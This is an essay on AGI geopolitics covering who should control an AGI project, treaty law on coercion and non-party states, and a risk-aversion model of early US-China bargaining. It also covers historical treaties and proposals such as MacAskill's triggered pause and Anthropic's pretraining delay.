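Their most controversial reason is that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or by a strong leader. In the eight countries most likely to join an AGI project, 31% did. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a copy of the note with its footnotes, lists the eight as the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

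The survey appears to be the one in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries. Weighting by population could explain why the 64% is so much higher. About two-fifths of the people in those countries live in India, where 85% approved of at least one of the two systems, compared with 8% in Sweden. Weighting by population is reasonable for a world government in which each person has one vote, but it makes the result depend heavily on India, and the survey did not include China. Approving of a strong leader also does not mean rejecting elections, and Pew found that majorities in every country polled considered representative democracy a good system. The figures give some reason for caution about global democracy, but they do not show that most of humanity would vote for a dictator.

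MacAskill and Hadshar also offer a simple model of why several governments are safer than one. If each leader has a 20% chance of authoritarian ambitions, and four of them would have to conspire to seize the project, the risk falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes the leaders' ambitions are independent, but authoritarian movements spread from country to country. A government with all the data centres on its own soil also might not need partners.

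The eight countries have about 750 million inhabitants, so the coalition would leave out roughly ten of every eleven people. Having a say is what matters to those people, and by that standard a board answering to 750 million foreigners is not much better than a board answering to one. The variety of views among the rulers may improve their decisions, but it does not give anyone else the right to challenge those decisions. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, add that the countries building the technology are mainly in the Global North, while its effects are likely to fall disproportionately on vulnerable countries in the Global South.

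The list of members is also hard to defend on democratic grounds alone. Each of the eight builds frontier AI, is a close American ally or makes something essential to the chip industry. Brazil and South Africa hold competitive elections but are excluded. Public hostility to world government is a weak excuse for leaving them out. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli found that international majorities reject it only when the kind of government is unspecified and each country counts equally.

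MacAskill and Hadshar want outsiders to receive major benefits from AGI and credible reassurance that the project will respect their sovereignty, partly because frightened countries might steal the technology or attack. These terms are sensible, but the coalition sets them. The case for a small membership is strongest as a claim about what the United States would accept. Justifying it to the people left out would require at least some procedure through which they can object.

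### A treaty signed under threat

Suppose a state with a decisive advantage sends its neighbour a treaty and warns that its drones will disable the neighbour's army unless the neighbour signs. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes the whole treaty void, and the neighbour keeps the right to contest it even after years of compliance.

Article 52 covers only unlawful force. Bothe (1967), in *Comments on Arts. 49 and 70 of the ILC's 1966 Draft Articles*, explained that under the draft of this article, a treaty is void if a *forbidden* threat or use of force produced it. Peace terms that follow a lawful war of self-defence can therefore stand. The article also excludes economic pressure. Some developing countries wanted to include it, but the conference that adopted the Convention settled for condemning it in a separate declaration. A dominant state that threatened to withhold its AI-designed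 medicines would probably obtain a valid treaty. It might not even need to make a threat, because its neighbour could see the possible consequences of refusing.

Article 52 protects strong states too. If China threatened to bomb American data centres unless the United States signed a treaty, the United States could later argue that the treaty was void. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that mutual threats of sabotage will lead the two countries to negotiate.

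A country that cannot resist the original threat will also struggle to get anyone to treat the treaty as invalid. The article is therefore more useful as a reason to negotiate while every party can still refuse than as a remedy afterwards.

### A ban enforced on states that never joined

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. Suppose most countries ratify it, and a country that has not then begins a training run that the agreement forbids.

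Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 adds that the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Treaty members could still refuse to sell chips to an outside state, since that restricts only their own conduct. But their treaty could not make an airstrike on that state's data centre lawful.

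There are two ways to bind the outsider without a new signature. Article 38 recognises that a treaty's rule can become customary law, but this usually takes longer than a training run, and a state that has objected from the start can generally claim an exemption. The United Nations Security Council can act faster. States agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when they joined the United Nations, so the Council could impose a ban on an outsider that never accepted it. In 2004 it used this power to require every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But any of the five permanent members can veto a decision, so this would not work if the outsider were one of them or were protected by one.

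The outsider's moral position is weaker than its legal one. Its training run would endanger people who never agreed to it, so the taxi argument applies to the outsider as much as to OpenAI. A passenger who grabs the wheel to stop the jump does not wrong the driver. How far this justifies force depends on how likely the disaster is, and the agreement's supporters cite many experts who put the chance of extinction at around 10%. The outsider could fairly reply that countries already ahead in AI wrote the rules and kept their lead.

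A treaty can extend rights to outsiders more easily than duties. Article 36 presumes that an outside state accepts a right the parties meant to give it. Under Article 37, the parties cannot withdraw that right without the state's consent if they intended it to be permanent. A coalition of democracies could use these rules to turn its promises about sovereignty and shared benefits into legal rights for countries that never joined, though those rights would be only as strong as the coalition's willingness to honour them.

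### An autocrat who signs for a population

A Chinese leader's ratification would bind China, though no Chinese voter chose him. International law has good reason to allow this, because a rule that recognised only elected governments would make treaties with China or Russia impossible. But a treaty between the United States and China would then have the consent of at most one of the two peoples, and only in the thin sense that Americans elected their government.

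Excluding autocracies would not help their populations. China's 1.4 billion people, who have no voice in their own government, would have none in the coalition either. MacAskill and Hadshar remain reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over an AGI project, and Pettit's argument gives them some support. Seats on the board would go to the rulers, who could use what they gained to increase their control over everyone else.

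Whether an autocrat can legitimately consent to a treaty for his people may depend on what the treaty does. Rost describes fiduciary theory, which bases a state's authority on its duty to act in its people's interest, as a trustee manages money for a child. The people need not have chosen the trustee, but they must be able to revoke the arrangement. On this view, an autocrat could legitimately accept a ban on systems that might kill his citizens, since they would very probably agree if asked, but not a share of superintelligence that would let him rule for ever, because they could then never revoke his authority. Many real treaties would partly protect citizens and partly entrench their rulers. A pact that restrained both countries' AI developers but gave each government exclusive control of the most capable systems might protect Chinese citizens from extinction while making it harder for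 them ever to change their government.

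## The argument for agreeing while the winner is unknown

Forethought's March 2026 paper on post-AGI agreements argues that the United States and China should agree early, while neither knows which of them would dominate, because each can then protect itself against losing by promising to share if it wins. Whether or not a Chinese leader has the right to speak for his people, he has something to offer the United States today because China might still win. If the United States had already won, it would gain little by making concessions to get his signature.

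Forethought compares agreeing while the winner is unknown to buying insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy when neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but no insurer will sell her one after it has struck. The paper also discusses wagers between individuals on how rich the future will be or which moral theory is right. Forethought guesses that a bargain between great powers is the most promising kind of early deal and also the hardest to achieve.

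### The gamble in numbers

Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Whichever gains a decisive strategic advantage will control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Each state values r units at log₁₀ r, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

A state with probability p of winning values winning at 4 and losing at 0, so the gamble has an expected value of 4p. Receiving 10^(4p) units for certain has the same value. At even odds, this is 100 units. An equal split would guarantee each state 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

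The state would take any guaranteed share above 10,000^p, and its rival would take any share above 10,000^(1−p). Whatever remains after both have their minimum is the surplus from the deal:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10,000^p − 10,000^(1−p)

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
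| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, either state would settle for as little as 1% of the total. Both would accept an equal split if p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, the favourite would rather risk losing than accept 5,000. A deal is still possible when the United States has a 99% chance of winning, but it would insist on at least 91% of the total.

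These figures depend heavily on how badly the loser fares. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, the gamble at even odds would be worth 3,162 units, and an equal split would be a much smaller improvement. The argument therefore appeals most to people who think a defeated country would lose nearly everything. Someone who agrees with James Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive should expect the loser to keep a lot, and should see less need for insurance.

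### What waiting costs

Suppose p is 0.5 today, but next year's news will move it to either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The surplus will then be 6,016 either way, compared with 9,800 today.

The same thing happens from other starting points because S is concave, meaning its graph curves downwards. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, the surplus is 8,409. News that lowered this chance to 70% would add 944 units to the surplus, but news that raised it to 90% would remove 2,392. If both are equally likely, the expected surplus falls to 7,685. The loss is larger than the gain because each additional percentage point raises the favourite's minimum by more than the one before.

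Forethought assumes that both states agree on the odds and have already accounted for everything they know, so neither can predict whether the next piece of news will raise or lower p. Forethought proves that, under these assumptions, the expected surplus cannot grow over time, whatever the current odds.

However, the harm is smaller than the drop in surplus from 9,800 to 6,016 suggests. The states still have 10,000 units to divide after the news, and at 90% both would still accept an equal split, but their bargaining power has changed. If they divide the surplus equally, the favourite gets 6,989 units and its rival gets 3,011. A state that does not yet know which of these it will get values the prospect the same as a guaranteed 4,587 units. Waiting therefore leaves it worse off by the equivalent of 413 of the 5,000 units it could have had, or 8%, even though the surplus has shrunk by 39%.

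The states lose much more by waiting if the news that arrives before they sign is more decisive. If the odds will jump to 95 to 5 before they sign, the prospect is worth 3,880 units to each of them today. At 99 to 1 it is worth 2,052, and if one state will win outright before they sign, it is worth only 100. The two governments lose fairly little by waiting if they can count on stopping to sign at 90 to 10. They probably can't, since a lead in AI may be hard to recognise until it is already decisive.

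The favourite may still want to wait. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and news will soon move this to either 60% or 100%. If the two states divide the surplus equally now, the United States gets 5,789 units and China gets 4,211. If they wait, the United States is equally likely to end up with all 10,000 units or with 5,106. It values that prospect at 7,145 units, so it would wait. China values waiting at only 70 units.

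Forethought answers that China can persuade the United States to sign early by offering it the larger share. If China offered 7,200 units and kept 2,800, both would be better off than if they waited. This follows the Coase theorem, under which parties who can bargain freely will find a way to avoid a delay that destroys value and will share the savings. China would even get a larger share than its 20% chance of winning might suggest. But its leader would have to sign a treaty that openly made his country the junior partner, and the United States would have to honour the treaty after it no longer needed to.

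### Where the premises may fail

A government that valued every unit equally would gain nothing from this bargain. At even odds, it would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than its share of an equal split. All the surplus in the example comes from risk aversion, and logarithmic values imply strong risk aversion. In a simpler example, Forethought uses the square root of resources instead. If the two powers valued resources this way, the surplus at even odds would halve to about 4,900, and both would accept an equal split only if each had between about a 30% and a 70% chance of winning.

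It is unclear which assumption fits governments best. Most citizens would probably be cautious, since a thousandfold increase in wealth would give them nearly everything they want. A ruler who wanted his ideology to prevail everywhere, or who saw second place as defeat, might prefer the gamble. Forethought acknowledges that the value of additional resources may diminish more slowly for people with impartial moral aims than for people who want the resources for themselves.

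Even a government that did not mind risk would have a reason to agree if the race were dangerous. Suppose racing carried a 10% chance of leaving both states with nothing. At even odds, each would value the gamble at about 4,500 units, and a deal would gain them about 1,000 between them. This is a good reason to agree before the race causes damage, but it does not depend on the winner being unknown, because the combined gain would be the same if the United States were a 99% favourite.

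Each side may also think it will win. The United States leads in models and chips, while China leads in industrial robots and energy, so both have some grounds for confidence. With logarithmic values, a deal is still possible when both are very confident. If each government gives itself a 90% chance of winning, each demands at least 3,981 units, which leaves 2,038 to divide. No division satisfies both if each puts its chance above about 92%, or above about 70% with square-root values.

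Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite research that attributes some of the danger of war to states' tendency to overestimate their own chances. Such overconfidence also weakens the case for agreeing early. Two governments that each expect the news to favour them will both want to wait, and the news might help them agree. If each gave itself a 95% chance of winning, they could not agree on anything. If the news then convinced both that the odds were 90 to 10, they would have a surplus of 6,016 to divide.

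The prize may also be hard to divide. Emery-Xu and colleagues reject the idea that rivals in such a race are bargaining over shares of a pie, because the winner may suddenly gain a great deal of power. Governments could divide minerals, or even stars, but they could not each have a monopoly on force. A state that wants the power to stop anyone from ever threatening it would have little use for half of that power.

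Rivals can sometimes get around this by trading something else. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing. But when technological pre-eminence is very valuable, whether the pact prevents a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Forethought argues for early deals mainly on the grounds that everyone who signs expects to gain and nobody else is hurt. It adds that outsiders should prefer a future with two centres of power, since a single autocrat could impose his values on everyone and leave them nowhere else to go. It likens the powers' uncertainty to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. The less the parties know about who will win, the more their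 terms should resemble rules that are good for all of them.

Forethought concedes that this veil is only partial, and for most countries it hardly exists. Kenya, for example, already knows that it will not win. The model implies that a state with no chance of winning would accept anything above the 1 unit it expects to be left with. Kenya therefore gets almost none of the bargaining power that uncertainty about the winner gives China against the United States.

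### When revealing capabilities calms a race

Two governments need some idea of their odds of winning before they can strike a bargain of this kind. The obvious way to get one is to show each other their AI capabilities, but this can make the race either safer or more dangerous.

In the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues built, two states compete to develop a powerful military technology. Each has a certain research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety reduces the chance that the technology causes a disaster, which would hurt both states equally, but it also slows the state down. Two other quantities matter:

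- **Decisiveness** is how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race.
- **Enmity** is how much a state loses if its rival wins and no disaster follows. At the maximum of 1, this is as bad for it as the disaster.

If both states know the gap between them, how careful they are depends on its size. If the gap is large, the leader can be careful without losing its lead, and the other state has little to gain by skipping precautions. If it is small, each can win by taking slightly more risk than its rival, so both abandon precautions.

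In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5 and so a 50% chance of disaster. If the gap shrinks to 0.09, the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

Averaged over all possible gaps, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads are very decisive. In the paper's main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, this happens once a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. The model also implies that states are at least as safe when they do not know even their own capability, since they cannot tell whether cutting corners will help them.

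This is awkward for negotiators because the surplus from a deal is largest when the odds are even, which is also when rivals are most likely to start cutting corners once they see how close they are. Negotiators might do better to agree on limits first and exchange detailed information afterwards. The result also complicates Sarah Kreps's case for openness. Her main concern was that ignorance could lead to war, whereas the model deals only with accidents caused by haste. Openness between close rivals could reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of accidents.

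Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race | The United States wrongly believed it was far behind in long-range missiles and built them rapidly |
| **Capabilities public** | The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the United States hurried to put up its own satellite | Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind and do not try to catch up |

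The missile case shows how badly secrecy can mislead a government. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, partly because countries without nuclear weapons also have to consider the retaliation that a weapons programme might provoke.

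An experiment gives some reason to doubt that a state will relax when it knows it is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward 1 step. Unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but raised the risk of a setback at the end. Players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and tended to take more when they fell behind.

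The finding about falling behind is tentative. The researchers had planned to test whether players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and found no difference. They looked at race position only afterwards, and its effect was statistically significant in one version of their analysis but not in another. By contrast, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races between states, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up if it is not very capable or the two states are only moderately hostile.

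Even a safety warning can reveal how far a developer has got, because an AI company can warn others about a dangerous capability only after seeing evidence of it (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). In Ding's model, paying companies to issue warnings can produce more of them, but it can also make each one more likely to spur a rival to speed up. Adding a confidential channel with a smaller audience can reduce this effect. If a company's only motive is to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone, its voluntary warnings still lower the overall risk.

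### Treaties made before the stakes were known

Governments have several times signed treaties setting rules for a new domain before anyone knew what it was worth. These treaties show what leading states have been willing to sign early, but not whether states would share a decisive advantage, because none of the domains would have let the winner dominate everyone else.

By the late 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States claimed nothing but was well ahead in exploration. The US Office of Technology Assessment's 1989 chapter *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention* estimates that American expeditions had created a basis for claiming 80% of the continent. According to Shapley's *Antarctic Treaty*, the immediate push for a treaty came from Australia. The Soviet Union had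 research stations in the sector Australia claimed, and Australia feared that the Soviets would stay and announce their own claim.

The Antarctic Treaty, which the United States proposed in May 1958 and twelve countries signed in December 1959, reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and opens every station to inspection. No country had to give up a territorial claim, but nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen one. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Casey and the Antarctic Treaty negotiations* describes this freeze as the core of the draft and a major sticking point with the Soviet Union. The freeze has held ever since. The United States conceded little, since it kept whatever rights it had. According to *Cold Calculations*, the treaty also made Antarctica the world's first "atom-free zone", which Washington had not intended.

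The negotiators left out minerals because nobody urgently needed rules for them and a broader treaty would have been harder to agree. In 1981 the parties decided to negotiate on minerals, partly because they thought they were much more likely to agree before anyone made a major discovery. This is close to Forethought's argument. They completed a convention in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify it and pressed for a ban instead. In 1991 the parties agreed to prohibit mining, which turned out to be easier than agreeing how to exploit minerals that nobody had found.

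**Outer space.** In the late 1950s, some American government lawyers wanted to delay making space law. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, quotes the navy's chief lawyer, who compared making such law then to writing a highway code without knowing how cars perform. By early 1966, when a Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon, waiting looked riskier. State Department officials feared that astronauts would arrive before governments could agree to ban territorial claims.

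On 7 May, President Lyndon Johnson (1966) proposed a treaty under which no country could claim sovereignty over the Moon. A United Nations document records that the American ambassador took an outline to his Soviet counterpart four days later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967.

EBSCO's *Outer Space Treaty Takes Effect* notes that nobody could be sure at the time who would reach the Moon first. A writer in The Space Review argues that this was why Johnson offered to renounce claims to the Moon. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union was on track to get there, so he might have lost the race. A critic in the same magazine objects that this account cites no government documents showing that either country wanted to own the Moon. The State Department did warn that territorial claims "would extend existing conflicts beyond the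 confines of earth", which shows that the fear of claims was real but does not prove that Johnson expected to lose.

The treaty bans territorial claims in space, nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. When American astronauts planted a flag there in 1969, NASA declared that it was not a territorial claim. The winner therefore kept its word, but gave up little by doing so. The *Chicago Tribune* had already said there was "nothing to gain" from a military base on the Moon. Many scholars believe that the superpowers would never have signed if they could have put useful weapons in space.

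The treaty did less to restrain a weapon that one side wanted. Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile designed to enter orbit and drop its warhead before completing a full circuit. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said this did not break the treaty because the missile never completed an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed, but the White House chose not to accuse Moscow of a violation.

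The deep seabed mining rules in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention placed much heavier demands on the leading states. In the 1970s many governments expected great wealth from metal-rich nodules on the ocean floor, and companies from the United States and a few other industrial countries were best placed to mine them. The convention declared these minerals the common heritage of mankind and set up an International Seabed Authority with its own mining enterprise. Private miners would have to share technology and accept limits on production, and President Reagan refused to sign.

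In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed rules to win over the industrial countries. They dropped compulsory technology transfer and the production limits, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, without going through the Authority.

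Forethought's argument depends on uncertainty about who will win, and the seabed negotiators had little of it. In 1982 they did not know what the nodules were worth, but they had a good idea who could mine them first. Being unsure of a prize's value does not give the likely winner a reason to share it.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 came ten years after the first landing. It declared the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind and left the detailed rules until mining was about to become feasible. *The Province of All Mankind* describes how American aerospace and mining companies had fought to keep those resources open. Both superpowers insisted on their right to exploit them, and neither they nor China joined the agreement. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its companies own whatever they extract in space.

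## The argument for waiting, and ways to choose the moment

Most treaties that governments signed before they knew the stakes required little of the leading state. An early agreement on AI would require much more. The main reason to wait is that the negotiators would know very little about the technology they were governing.

### A dilemma with a deadline

To steer a technology away from harm, a society has to know what harm it does while it can still change it. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) argued that a society rarely has this knowledge and the ability to change the technology at the same time, and called the problem the dilemma of control. Collingridge's best-known statement of it, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious,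 change has become slow and expensive because competition, long lead times and scale have entrenched the technology.

Collingridge thought that governments should accept their ignorance rather than try to get better at forecasting, and should prefer decisions that they can later reverse or correct.

In the Collingridge dilemma, acting late is difficult but still possible. Governments took decades to remove lead from petrol after they knew it was harmful, but they did it. If one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, the others would lose the chance to act late, and they might not know beforehand when that would happen. The winner could still watch the effects of AI and rewrite the rules whenever it liked. Waiting is therefore much safer for a state that expects to win than for everyone else.

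### What an early agreement could get wrong

Early rules often target the wrong thing. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives two American examples. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. In 2024 California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built one of the world's best reasoning models on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

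California could have corrected the figure only by passing another bill. Correcting it in a treaty would require the consent of governments that might by then be profiting from the loophole. But both examples concern technical details, so they count against a treaty that fixes a training cost for twenty years, and much less against one that sets up a procedure for updating the figure or forbids one state from disarming another.

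Governments might also give away something whose value they do not understand. Forethought favours early deals between great powers, but its main worry is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. It gives the example of the vouchers for a share of the national wealth that the Russian government gave to every citizen in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew nothing about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A country that next year signed away its claim to resources in space could make the same mistake.

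Forethought suggests some protections for deals between individuals. Society could cap what anyone may stake, perhaps at 10% of their eventual share. The parties could also agree that their deal is void if a future AI model, chosen in advance, decides that they reasoned badly when they made it. This second protection would be risky between great powers, because the state that had won would have a strong incentive to argue that the deal was a mistake, and it might control the model that decides.

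Better advice may be available later, some of it from AI. MacAskill expects AI to make political deliberation much more efficient by the time an intelligence explosion is close. The warning signs would also be clearer by then, so more leaders would take the problem seriously. In the surplus model described earlier, waiting until the odds reached 90 to 10 left each side with the equivalent of 8% less than it could have had. Advice that improved the deal by a tenth would make up for that. If the odds reached 99 to 1 before anyone signed, the advice would have to make the deal more than twice as good.

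Unfortunately, AI will probably give its best advice just when AI research is moving fastest and the odds can change most quickly. American companies would also own the best AI advisers, so a Chinese negotiator would have little reason to trust their models' opinions on how to divide the future.

### Building capacity and deciding later

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate well later. They call this radical optionality, and base it on four assumptions:

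1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

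An earlier draft by Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Without that assumption, people who expect a catastrophe can also accept the argument.

The proposed measures are fairly modest. Companies would report safety results to a government office, which would hire experts and test models itself. The law would protect whistleblowers. Legislators could write if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. The budget is radical, because Winter and Bullock would spend an almost unlimited amount on such measures. Given the stakes, they think a policy with a 95% chance of achieving nothing can still be worth its cost. They think a treaty banning frontier AI development is a bad idea and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe.

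Supporters of a treaty need most of the same institutions. A government that cannot measure its own companies' progress cannot tell whether they have crossed an agreed threshold, let alone convince a rival that they have not.

But the strategy would give other states little extra bargaining power. Its stated purpose is to keep options open for democratic governments, but in practice the US government would hold most of those options. Winter and Bullock want it to share information about AI capabilities with close allies, which excludes China and most of the world. They acknowledge that even the European Union can learn much less than the United States about the leading models, because most of the developers are American.

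One of their proposals, that the government help companies protect their models from theft, would weaken other countries' position. MacAskill counts the threat of theft, along with refusing to supply essential equipment and nuclear retaliation, among the things that still give other countries leverage before an intelligence explosion. The US government has good reasons to stop thieves, including terrorists and criminals. But if it secured its models and postponed every commitment, it would keep its own options open while other countries lost leverage.

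*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, proposes a more international version of the idea. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Countries that helped to build these tools would at least understand how a slowdown could work and would already be talking to each other, though they would still have no right to demand a slowdown.

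### A trigger, a pause and a convention

MacAskill's plan would commit the leading state to act at a time that nobody can yet predict. Governments would first agree on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts would then decide when AI had crossed that threshold, using test results, investment and economic statistics as guidelines. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once the panel declared that this had happened.

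During that month, delegates would draft treaties on matters such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Any country that verifiably paused its own frontier development, and did not try to steal models, could send delegates. MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final decision so that the convention is politically feasible, much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter.

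An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a pause for companies that would also begin on a signal. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop some of its research, and other developers would be notified and stop related work until precautions were in place. The start of an intelligence explosion is harder to recognise than a failed test, so MacAskill's panel would probably have to rely on forecasts, as Anthropic did when it judged that it had met its own threshold.

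If the panel acted too early, the delegates would know little more than negotiators do today. Some might make generous promises about a future they did not believe in, and the United States would find it harder to stop its companies a second time. MacAskill replies that the convention would do no significant harm if progress was slow. That underrates the harm of a false alarm, because some governments would feel foolish and ignore the next call.

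Acting too late would be worse. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster, while China's continues at today's pace. If the panel took three months to notice, the gap would grow to 34 months of progress at that pace. The delegates would then be negotiating with a state that might soon be able to ignore them. MacAskill thinks an explosion would most likely last many months or a few years. If it were faster, he says, an advance agreement could make the pause start automatically, before the delegates left for the talks.

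The leader would also lose some of its lead if rivals did not join the pause. In the table, the leader's research becomes ten times faster at the trigger, and the rival's becomes ten times faster only when it reaches the same point. The last two columns show how far apart they are by then, in months of progress at today's pace.

| Lead at the trigger | Lead after a one-month pause | Final gap without the pause | Final gap with the pause |
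|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 70 months | 60 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 30 months | 20 months |
| 1 month | None | 10 months | None |

With a seven-month lead, the United States could pause alone for a month and still end up five years ahead. With a three-month lead, the same pause would lose it a third of its final advantage, and a three-month convention would use up the whole lead. If China paused as well, neither would lose ground to the other, so the United States has a strong reason to make attending the convention attractive. A single American company has far less time to spare than the country, because its nearest competitors are also American. A government order that paused all of them together would solve that problem.

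### Why six weeks can mean two days

These sums assume that a month's pause stops a month of progress. A recent delay at Anthropic shows how wrong this can be. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the company's announcement, which says it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

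The AI Futures Project then estimated how long this would delay dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, according to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The forecasters estimate that starting one training run six weeks late would delay dangerous AI by only two to three days, because Anthropic's researchers would go on running experiments and improving their methods in the meantime, with help from the models they already have. A run that starts in January can use whatever they learned in November and December. One reader of the announcement also wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time refining it anyway.

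A rule that limits the use of new models in AI research has more effect, because it slows the loop through which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that AI able to do nearly all office work would arrive about four weeks later with a 14-day wait throughout the explosion, and three and a half to five months later with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

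In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasters' model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might add a year or two. Häggström had compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the lower speed from 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

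MacAskill's convention would face the same problem. If "pausing frontier development" meant only that companies started no new training runs, the United States could keep almost all of its lead, but foreign delegates would be negotiating while American research continued. If it also meant stopping research, the delegates would get a real standstill, but the leader would lose as much of its lead as the table shows. The treaty would have to specify which, because a leading state would prefer to stop only new training runs.

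A month may also be the wrong length. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks pacing should give companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards and need not mean a fixed delay. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a long joint slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he supports seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls.

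Their disagreement is partly about how much safety work a short delay can accomplish. If Lifland is right that the work takes years, no American lead is long enough for it, and the United States needs an agreement with China before it can slow down sufficiently. If Amodei is right that careful companies can make the risks very small, they may be able to do much of the work in the months already available.

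### Agreements that expire

Governments could also sign an interim agreement now that sets temporary rules and a date for negotiating their replacement, as the first Intelsat agreements did. This suits a field in which negotiators expect to learn a lot soon. For example, states could cap training runs for three years while a joint body studies what permanent rules should cover.

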